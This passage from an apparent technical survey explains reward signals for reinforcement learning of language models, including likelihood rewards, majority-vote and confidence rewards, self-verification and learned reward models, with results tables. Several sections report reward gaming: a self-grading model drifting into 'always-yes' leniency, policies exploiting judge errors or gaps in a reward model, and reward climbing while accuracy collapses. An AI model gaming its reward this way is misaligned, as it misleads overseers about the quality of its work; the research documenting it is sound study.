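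RLPR therefore uses the mean, which allows longer references. When Yu and colleagues used the product instead, their model's score on TheoremQA, a set of science questions, fell from 55.4 to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. But the mean is no longer the probability of a correct answer, and a low probability on one important token may barely reduce it. If the reference is "the reading is not normal" and the policy gives "not" a probability of 0.1 and every other word 0.9, the mean is still 0.74.

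RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The amount subtracted is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO would cancel it. Setting negative results to zero does make a difference, because it gives the same score to all reasoning that makes the reference less probable than it is without reasoning. Without this step, the TheoremQA score was 2.7 points lower.

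VeriFree and RLPR score only the reasoning, because the reference has replaced the policy's answer. RLPR's update then reinforces the reasoning and the original answer together, so a wrong answer after good reasoning gets full credit. Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), the method of Xiao and colleagues, scores the answer itself. It asks how probable the reference would be after the kinds of reasoning that lead to this answer:

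CER(a) = Σ_j π(a | s_j) · π(a\* | s_j) / Σ_j π(a | s_j)

Here *a* is the policy's answer, *a\** is the reference, and s₁, s₂, … are the pieces of reasoning the policy has already written for the same prompt. Each piece counts in proportion to how likely it is to produce *a*. The following made-up probabilities are for the quantum physics question, with one sound piece of reasoning and one confused one.

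| Answer | Probability after sound reasoning | Probability after confused reasoning | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| "It is not deterministic" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| "Yes" | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The second answer shares no words with the reference but gets nearly the same score, because both tend to follow from the same reasoning. A wrong answer can also gain credit this way. In one training example, the reference was 14, and the wrong answer 13 received 0.313 while 94 received almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues see this as a reward for being close, but for a question that asks how many numbers meet a condition, it is undeserved credit, or a false positive.

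### Gains and costs against a judge

Xiao and colleagues timed several of these rewards on the same four GPUs. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers with a reference. The number beside CER shows how many pieces of reasoning CER used.

| Reward | Average on six benchmarks | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 45.2 hours |
| Rule-based check | 47.6 | 54.7 hours |
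| VeriFree | 44.9 | 58.7 hours |
| Judge | 47.7 | 57.5 hours |
| CER, 2 | 47.7 | 52.2 hours |
| CER, 4 | 48.0 | 55.6 hours |
| CER, 16 | 48.7 | 67.4 hours |

CER can match the judge in 9% less time, or score one point higher in 17% more time. A judge this small already uses little compute, so there is little to save. The times cover the whole run, including writing the answers, so they only roughly measure how much compute each reward uses.

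VeriFree's low score conflicts with its developers' own results. Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with VeriFree and with the same judge, and tested both on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. But Yu and colleagues also found VeriFree weaker when they ran it themselves. It averaged 49.4 over seven benchmarks, against 52.0 for training with the judge and 53.6 for RLPR. Each group reported the highest score for its own method. Yu and colleagues also found that VeriFree's results depended heavily on the wording of the training prompt, which may explain part of the disagreement.

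All three teams trained and tested only on questions that have a correct answer, and most of the test questions were multiple-choice or mathematical. Their results show that a policy's own probabilities can replace a judge that compares short answers with a reference. The blood-pressure explanation is a different problem, because many good explanations would have little in common with any reference.

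### Good answers unlike the reference

Suppose the doctor's reference explains what each of the two figures in a blood pressure reading measures, but the policy's plan compares blood vessels to a garden hose under pressure. A patient might find the comparison just as clear. But a likelihood reward pushes the policy away from this plan because it makes the doctor's sentences less probable.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, tried to loosen this constraint. DARL keeps RLPR's average token probability and adds a small bonus for answers that differ from the reference. Call the average probability of the reference *r\** and that of the policy's own answer *r*. The gap is Δ = r\* − r, or zero if the policy's own answer is the more probable one. The reward is then

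0.99 · r\* + 0.01 · Δ, if Δ is at most r\*/10

0.99 · r\*, if Δ is larger

If *r\** is 0.80, an answer with *r* = 0.75 has a gap of 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.08, and earns a bonus of 0.0005. An answer with *r* = 0.70 has a gap of 0.10 and earns no bonus. The limit grows with *r\**, so an answer can fall further below *r\** and still earn a bonus on prompts where the policy already assigns the reference a high probability.

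The bonus is at most 0.001, although GRPO may magnify it when the other scores in a group are nearly equal. It also does not cover the case in the objection. If the policy assigns a higher probability to its hose explanation than to the doctor's text, the gap and the bonus are both zero.

DARL beat RLPR by an average of 9.5 points on seven benchmarks of logic, coding and writing, but most of that lead probably didn't come from DARL's bonus. On three of these benchmarks, Huang and colleagues also tested DARL without the bonus. It averaged 59.2, compared with about 52.8 for RLPR. Adding the bonus raised the average to 62.6, a gain of 3.45 points. On WritingBench, where a model grades the writing, the bonus raised the score from 67.5 to 70.9.

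The training questions all had reference answers, and most asked for reasoning, so the writing score measures how well the training carries over to another kind of task. The same base model with its developer's ordinary instruction training scored 80.7. Huang and colleagues also showed that DARL makes the policy more likely to give alternative answers, but another model had written those alternatives by rewording the reference. The test therefore covers differences in wording, but not differences in content like the hose explanation's.

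Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, applied a likelihood reward directly to open-ended writing. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model: the lower the average log-probability of the tokens, the higher the perplexity. OPERA still needs a reference response for each prompt, and it combines two scores:

- The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the system calculates how probable the reference is after each one, reasoning included. An answer's score is the share of the other 15 that it beats.
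- The system also follows the reference's probability through the reasoning. A step counts if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and makes the reference more probable. The score is tanh(n/2), where *n* is the number of such steps, so two steps give 0.76 and four give 0.96.

The reward is 0.3 times the first score plus 0.7 times the second. Ranking avoids the problem of tiny probabilities for long references. But it always spreads the first score from 0 to 1, so when all 16 answers are equally good, the differences in that score are noise.

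The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on four writing benchmarks, all graded by models. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate 20,000 synthetic examples of reasoning. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues replaced the perplexity reward with a judge and a rubric.

| Training | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
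| None | 35.8 | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| Imitation only | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Imitation, then rubric reward | 32.5 | 45.1 | 71.5 | 76.4 |
| Imitation, then OPERA | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

Imitation accounted for much of the total gain, including nearly 90% of it on Creative Writing V3. OPERA's largest improvement over imitation, 7.8 points on HelloBench generation, is smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 10. Its 1.6-point gain on WritingBench is more convincing because the standard deviation there is only about 0.6.

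OPERA beat the rubric reward on all four benchmarks, but this comparison barely tests the objection. The rubric judge also saw the reference, with instructions to focus on where the answer differed from it, so both rewards could punish a good answer for being different. The rubric was also weak. It applied the same four general criteria to every writing prompt, and on three of the benchmarks it left the model worse than imitation alone did.

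More direct evidence comes from comparing the scores with GPT-4o's grades on eight answers to each of 50 writing prompts. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.54, which means that, if there were no ties, the scores and grades agreed on which of two answers was better about 77% of the time. By the argument about the generation-verification gap, this is accurate enough for training to help at first. The comparison doesn't show whether the disagreements were mostly random or mostly involved good answers that took a different approach from the reference. Random errors would slow training down, while a consistent bias against those approaches would gradually remove them from the policy's writing. Doctors could test for this bias by writing pairs of equally good explanations, one close to the reference and one far from it, and comparing their scores.

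OPERA's reinforcement learning took just over six hours on 32 GPUs, or about 197 GPU-hours, for roughly 27,000 answers. Jiang and colleagues don't report a time for the rubric version, so we don't know how much compute OPERA saves. Its reward takes some compute, because the policy has to read the reference again after each step of its reasoning.

References also take human time, but only once per prompt. At ten minutes each, doctors would need 750 hours to write references for the 4,500 medical prompts in the RuscaRL experiments. Grading all 180,000 answers from that run, at two minutes each, would take 6,000 hours. Strong models can write references for much less money. Chang and colleagues found that these references worked well for BLEU, although scores based on very long ones agreed less often with human preferences. A policy can also write its own references, as the next section explains.

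## Can a model be rewarded for its own confidence or agreement?

The rewards in the previous section compare an answer with a reference that someone had to supply. Researchers have also tried to train models without a reference or a judge, using signals from the policy itself. These signals require almost no extra computation, because the policy already computes a probability for every token it writes and GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt.

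Certainty rewards use the token probabilities. An answer scores higher if the policy had little doubt about each next token. The usual measure of doubt is entropy, and the reward is the average entropy with a minus sign:

r = −(1/T) Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) ln p_t(v)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t(v) is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. Suppose the policy is about to describe the blood-pressure reading. If it gives "high" and "normal" a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one word 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.06, whichever word has the 99%. A related measure, self-certainty, is the distance between the policy's probabilities and an equal spread over the whole vocabulary. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reported that training with self-certainty as the only reward matched GRPO with rewards based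 on correct answers on mathematics.

Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same question. *TTRL* (2025) uses test-time reinforcement learning, which treats the most common final answer as correct and gives answers that match it a reward of 1 and all others 0. The model trains on the test questions without their correct answers. The trained models did better than a majority vote among the original model's answers, and nearly as well as models trained on the test questions with the correct answers.

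*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduces EMPO, which clusters answers by meaning and rewards each answer with the fraction of answers in its cluster. If eight answers form clusters of four, three and one, the rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32. A majority-vote reward would give advantages of +1, −1 and −1, so EMPO discourages the second most common answer much less.

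### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a policy answers a maths problem eight times. Five answers are 12, which is wrong, and three are 15, which is right.

| Answer | Number of answers | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.29 |

When the majority answer is wrong, the vote rewards it and penalizes the correct answer. The policy then gives the wrong answer more often, which makes it more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes checking the answers with an external tool. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead rewards the majority answer only when the majority is strong, which would probably exclude a vote of 5 to 3. This doesn't help when the policy makes the same mistake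 nearly every time. Developers can also pay for correct answers to the questions where the vote is least reliable, which a later section covers.

### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this cycle ends. Let p_k be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer in round *k*, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. If training fully optimised the policy in each round, the next probability would be

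p_{k+1} = p_k e^{1/β} / (p_k e^{1/β} + 1 − p_k)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^{1/β}. If β = 1 and the majority answer is wrong, its probability rises from 62.5% to 81.9%, 92.5% and then 97.1% over three rounds, while the probability of the right answer falls from 37.5% to 2.9%.

The theorem makes two assumptions: the same answer wins the vote in every round, and every update raises its probability. The probability of the majority answer then approaches 1, and the policy approaches

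π_∞(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / p₀, if y gives the majority answer

π_∞(y | x) = 0, otherwise

where π₀ is the original policy and p₀ is the probability it gave to the majority answer. In words, the policy ends up always giving the answer it initially preferred, with the same mixture of wordings and arguments as before. He and colleagues call this sharpening, and they extend the analysis to certainty rewards. The theorem also states a speed, with the probability of all other answers eventually shrinking by a factor of e^{−1/β} per round. Real training is slower, because each update goes only part of the way to the optimum.

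The first assumption is reasonable for large groups but less so for small ones. If each of eight answers has a 62.5% chance of being the wrong answer and a 37.5% chance of being the right one, the right answer wins the vote about 14% of the time and ties another 21%. Luck in the early rounds can therefore change the outcome.

Using a certainty reward, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 25 maths problems. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

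Sharpening a model on one problem can still correct its answers to others. In a second test, He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. Such transfer may explain how TTRL's models outperform the votes used to train them.

### Early gains and later collapse

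He and colleagues then trained the same model on about 17,000 maths problems with a majority-vote reward. On three sets of competition problems, it at first matched or beat a copy trained with the answer key. The reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five certainty and agreement rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

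The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities taught the policy to write very short answers, which raise that product. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly, and neither collapsed during the first pass through the data.

The starting model also affects how long training stays useful. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those from an answer key, falls below 1%. With settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, seven models reached it after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Developers could therefore use short runs to choose a base model. For these seven models, full training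 used 5.6 times as many tokens as the short runs. Reward accuracy as defined here requires an answer key, although He et al. say that their measure doesn't need one.

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. In runs of 600 steps, training was stable on 32 or 128 problems but always collapsed on 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of one maths competition, as in TTRL, improved scores on that competition and on another. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from the original as the one trained on 512.

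Another experiment by He et al. raises doubts about what the model learns in these small runs. They trained it on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After the first 100 steps, the majority answer didn't match the answer key on any of them, but scores on two competition benchmarks still rose, so the model can't have improved by learning correct answers to the training problems. Earlier research they cite attributes early gains partly to learning the expected output format, which would help even if the answers were wrong.

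### How collapse spreads between problems

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why more problems should make collapse more likely. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on shared parameters. Some parameters affect only a few problems, while others push all the answers in the same direction, for example towards a particular number or a shorter format. With *N* problems, parameters specific to one problem receive only 1/*N* of the training signal, but a shared parameter receives all of it. Adding problems therefore makes the policy take longer to settle on an answer to each one. Until it does, a small accidental push in the shared direction keeps growing, and the policy may eventually give the same answer to every problem.

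In Ding's simplified model, where each problem has two possible answers, collapse sets in above a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

Here δ is the size of the accidental push, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, and *G* is larger when the policy starts out less certain. With λ = 0.1, the critical number was 189 when the policy initially gave its preferred answer to each problem a probability of 54%, 536 at 62%, and 8,740 at 75%. Above about 79%, there was no collapse. In runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, chance level for two answers.

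Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. When Ding designed the network so that no parameter could shift all answers in the same direction, it never collapsed, and restoring such a parameter brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the formula doesn't reliably predict whether a real network will collapse. One network that it predicted would be stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Adding a bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced didn't preserve accuracy, because the network learned a different rule that produced balanced answers but was unrelated to the task. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

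### Answers that can't be counted

All of these experiments used problems with short answers that a program can compare. If a model writes eight explanations of a blood-pressure reading, the texts will all differ, so each gets one vote and there is no majority. EMPO groups answers by meaning, which requires deciding which differences matter. If any difference in content separates two explanations, there will be eight clusters, and if being about high blood pressure is enough to group them, there will be only one. In both cases all eight explanations get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them.

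A useful grouping would have to separate explanations that differ in important ways, such as whether they advise a repeat measurement. But deciding which differences are important is much of the work of writing a rubric. Even then, the reward would favour the most common advice, whether or not it was the best.

Certainty rewards can score any text, but entropy is just as high when the policy is split between synonyms, such as "high" and "raised", as when it is split between different claims, such as "high" and "normal". On a question with one short answer, much of the uncertainty may be about the answer itself. In a 150-word explanation, much of it is about wording, so the reward favours stock phrases.

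In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting one answer from eight, without any training at this stage. They used HealthBench, the set of health conversations also used in the RuscaRL experiments. GPT-4o graded the results against rubrics written by physicians. The best possible score is 1, and the standard error is about 0.01.

| Answer used | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
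|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| The one with the lowest perplexity | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| The one most predictable from the other seven | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| The one the model itself judges best | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| A new answer merged from all eight | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

The methods in the second and third rows are the closest equivalents of certainty and agreement for free text, and neither was clearly better than picking an answer at random. Asking the model to judge its own answers helped a little, and merging the answers helped most.

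### Merging answers into a reference

Compute as Teacher (CaT) turns the merged answer into a reward in four steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original policy merges them into one text, the pseudo-reference.
3. The frozen copy writes five or more yes/no criteria that describe the pseudo-reference.
4. A separate judge, GPT-4o, checks each of the eight answers against the criteria, and the reward is the share it meets.

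For a question about mild hypertension, Jayalath and colleagues give example criteria such as suggesting changes in diet and exercise, recommending a healthcare provider and avoiding a definitive diagnosis. An answer that meets four of five criteria scores 0.8. This is much more flexible than a vote, because two explanations can meet the same criteria in different words. The section after next covers rubric scoring in general.

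A pseudo-reference merged from several answers can combine their strengths. If one explanation describes both figures well and another recommends a repeat measurement, the pseudo-reference can do both, and the rubric rewards both. But if all eight explanations describe the reading as normal, the pseudo-reference will probably do so too, and the rubric may require it. Merging occasionally fixes an error that all the answers share. On a set of 500 maths problems, the merged answer was right when all eight were wrong about 1% of the time.

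Jayalath and colleagues compared CaT with training on the physicians' own rubrics. They also tried asking the judge directly whether an answer was equivalent to the pseudo-reference.

| Reward used in training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Equivalence to the pseudo-reference | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Rubric written from the pseudo-reference (CaT) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
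| Physicians' rubric | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

CaT did better than the physicians' rubrics with Gemma, equally well with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama. The result is remarkable for criteria that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote for itself, especially as the test used physicians' rubrics. But the standard errors of about 0.01 cover only variation between test questions. Repeated training runs could differ by more, so it is uncertain which rubrics work better. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement over the untrained models may come from learning what GPT-4o accepts.

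The merged pseudo-reference also improved the rubric. With Llama, the score was 0.38 with the merged reference, 0.34 when the criteria were written from the prompt alone, and 0.33 when the lowest-perplexity answer was used as the reference.

CaT doesn't need human labels, but it relies on a judge much stronger than the policy. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 when trained with a judge of its own size and 0.54 when trained with a 70-billion-parameter judge. A 70-billion-parameter model graded both runs, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

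The improvement is also limited because the eight answers become more alike as training continues, which leaves less to gain from merging them. By the end of training, the merged answers were hardly better than the policy's own.

### When the policy is its own judge

The policy can also grade its own answers, one at a time. Unlike a certainty reward, this requires the model to check the content of an answer after writing it. He et al. tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, and the models reached much higher accuracy with self-verification than with an entropy reward.

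Reward accuracy fell around step 200, when the policy began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the number of correct solutions continued to rise. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The original base version learned with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt. Self-verification therefore worked for longer than confidence as a reward here, but on a task where checking is unusually easy. The fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues is more encouraging for open-ended tasks, because training on the model's own judgements also worked there.

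*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-verification can also collapse. The tasks were instructions with exact requirements, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. During training, the model graded its own answers against a checklist, while programs measured the true result on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. The share of instructions followed fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Because the same parameters write and grade the answers, the model can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by grading more leniently. The paper calls this failure always-yes collapse, because the model comes to approve nearly everything.

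Leniency was only part of the problem. The model's judgement was also too poor to improve its performance on these tasks. When the judge was a frozen copy of the original policy, it couldn't become more lenient, but the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, no better than before training.

Soft-SVeRL adds several safeguards. The policy grades each criterion multiple times and trains as a judge on examples with known correct verdicts, and on its own recent answers where the repeated verdicts mostly agree. A penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on answers that failed at least one criterion. With only the known-verdict examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the score after 100 steps was 74.8%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

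These gains are small compared with those from an outside judge. A 20-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 82.4% in 200 steps, and a 120-billion-parameter one to 84.0%. The runs with safeguards lasted only 100 steps, while the collapse without them developed over 400, so it isn't clear how long the safeguards would work. The safeguards also need examples with known verdicts, which doctors would have to supply for the blood-pressure prompt by grading a sample of explanations.

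## Can a learned model stand in for human judges?

Doctors can't read every answer in a training run, but they can compare a few thousand pairs of answers, and a second model can learn from those comparisons to predict which answers they would prefer. Developers call this second model a reward model. They pay for the human judgement once, or in a few batches, and after that each score costs only the computation of running the model. The usual method has three steps:

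1. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. The reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher.
3. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's new answers.

### From comparisons to scores

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If answers *a* and *b* have scores r_a and r_b, the predicted probability that a person prefers *a* is

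P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the person made:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the calm, plain explanation of the blood-pressure reading and 0.2 to the one full of medical terms. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a doctor prefers the plain one. If the doctor does, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the doctor prefers the one full of medical terms, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the update changes the two scores nearly three times as much.

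Only the difference between scores affects the loss, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. The difference reflects how consistently people prefer one answer rather than how much better they think it is. If 73 of 100 doctors choose the plain explanation, the best-fitting difference is 1. If 99 choose it, the best-fitting difference is 4.6, even if each of them thinks it is only slightly better. A small fault that everyone notices can therefore lower an answer's score more than a serious one that divides opinion.

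### An hour of human time

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could train large neural network policies to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The experiments needed only 30 minutes to five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the policies did.

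On eight robot tasks, the policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. The games were harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons the policies did well on only some of them. They never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. A policy acting at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the contractors also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

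Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that a day of training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and that the 5,000 or so comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already similar, the paper expected little benefit from reducing the number of comparisons much further. This conclusion doesn't carry over to the blood-pressure prompt, because doctors' time costs far more than the minimum wage and reading two 150-word explanations takes longer than watching two clips.

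Two details of the method also matter for language models. The first concerns careless answers. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, one wrong click on an obvious pair produces a very large loss and can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that people choose at random 10% of the time:

P(a preferred to b) = 0.9 · σ(r_a − r_b) + 0.05

The probability now never falls below 5%, so a single comparison can't produce a loss above 3.0.

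The timing of the comparisons also matters. Christiano and colleagues normally collected them throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips didn't show everything the game rewards, so the reward model learned only part of it. A later section covers how policies exploit such gaps.

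### Human preferences for text

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and called the result InstructGPT. GPT-3 first learned to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking *K* answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers yields 36.

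These comparisons overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted (learned peculiarities of the training data) in a single pass. Processing all the comparisons from one prompt together solved this, and the model processed each answer only once. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters needed much more computation, and their training could be unstable.

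The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors whose data it was trained on. Those contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as the choice of another contractor in the group did. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

The reward model may still have had room to improve, by anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 percentage points. If any two contractors agree on 72.6% of pairs, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single contractor between 72.6% and 84% of the time. The match rate would be 72.6% if the contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, and 84% if the majority were equally large on every pair.

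Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people by dividing the contractors into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy fell only to 69.6%. Most of what the model learned was therefore shared by the whole team, although one company had hired and instructed all of them.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. In 73.4% of comparisons, they also preferred InstructGPT to a model that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. This second result is better evidence that the reward model helped.

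Ouyang and colleagues point out that the training aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. If those people, like the untrained patient, preferred the explanation that calls the reading normal, a reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would reward the same error.

### Judges that write before they decide

InstructGPT uses a scalar reward model, which is a language model whose layer for predicting the next token has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. It processes the prompt and the answer in one pass, without generating text. A generative judge keeps the original layer, so it can write. It typically receives instructions, the prompt and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and then names the better answer. Writing the reasoning makes it much slower than a scalar model.

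The reasoning lets the judge use more computation on a difficult comparison. Before choosing between two blood-pressure explanations, for example, it can check whether each one correctly describes what the two figures measure. Developers can change what the judge looks for by editing its instructions, and people can read its reasons. The reasoning also varies between attempts, so developers can run the same comparison several times and take the majority verdict. As with rubric verdicts, this improves accuracy only to the extent that the judge doesn't make the same mistakes each time.

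In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative version of the same 3-billion-parameter model on 40,500 human comparisons. The generative version was much better at picking the preferred answer on two benchmarks, but its advantage may come partly from better data. The dataset also included people's written reasons for their choices, and only the generative version learned from them.

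Written reasons may well be the more valuable part of human feedback, since a choice between two answers doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts criteria from human critiques and applies them to the much larger number of comparisons that come without reasons. A separate model, Meta-Critic, uses the criteria to reward the judge model during training for individual points in its reasoning as well as for its verdict. After training, the judge works without Meta-Critic. According to *EnGRICH*, this method improved results on seven reward-model benchmarks and in policy training.

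In reinforcement learning, the generative judge lost most of its lead. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, then tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of a fixed competitor. The policy scored 31.4 with the generative judge and 30.5 with the scalar model. They attribute the smaller lead to how developers turn the judge's verdict into a number. GRPO needs a score for each answer, so developers often show the judge the policy's answer beside a reference answer and use the probability that it picks the policy's answer as the score.

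The judge has usually reached a verdict by the end of its reasoning, so this probability is close to 0 or 1. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that 42.3% of the probabilities from a generative model that rates one answer at a time were below 0.1, and 46.0% were above 0.9. Two good explanations of different quality might score 0.98 and 0.99, but that difference is weak evidence of which is better.

### Turning verdicts into rankings

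Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) counts wins instead of using these probabilities. In its first version, the judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and an answer's reward is 0.1 times the number of others it beats. The table shows the results for the four blood-pressure explanations from the first section, along with the advantages that the marks out of ten produced there.

| Answer | Wins | Reward | Advantage from wins | Advantage from marks |
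|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, calm and plain; advises a repeat measurement | 3 | 0.3 | +1.34 | +1.00 |
| Correct and plain, but with no advice on what to do next | 2 | 0.2 | +0.45 | +0.33 |
| Correct, but full of medical terms | 1 | 0.1 | −0.45 | +0.33 |
| Tells the patient that the reading is normal | 0 | 0.0 | −1.34 | −1.67 |

Verdicts on separate pairs can contradict each other. The judge may pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, which gives each answer one win. To resolve this, RRC collects several votes on each pair and accepts the clearest verdicts first. If the votes are 7 to 1 for A over B, 6 to 2 for B over C, and 5 to 3 for C over A, it accepts the first two verdicts and discards the third because it contradicts them. Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

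When the judge's verdicts are consistent, four answers always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different. This casts doubt on the argument by Wang, Zhu and colleagues that win counts also reflect how far apart two answers are in quality, because a much better answer beats more competitors. In the table, the answers marked 7 end up on opposite sides of zero, while the false answer gets a smaller penalty than before. OPERA's ranking has the same weakness.

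The second version of RRC largely avoids this problem by comparing each answer with a fixed set of answers, called anchors, that a reference model wrote before training. Two equally good explanations can each beat six of eight anchors, and the false one may beat none. But if the policy improves until all its answers beat every anchor, the rewards are all equal and the policy stops learning. Adding anchors helped at first, but with 256 the results levelled off or became slightly worse.

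The main experiments used eight answers per prompt and eight anchors. The policy and reward models in the table each had 8 billion parameters, and the policy reasoned before answering. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 27.4.

| Reward | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8.2 hours | 33.2 |
| Generative judge, probability of the verdict | 10.5 hours | 35.8 |
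| Wins against the other answers | 13.2 hours | 38.7 |
| Wins against anchors | 10.6 hours | 39.4 |
| Wins against the other answers, eight votes | 15.2 hours | 40.0 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 11.8 hours | 41.3 |

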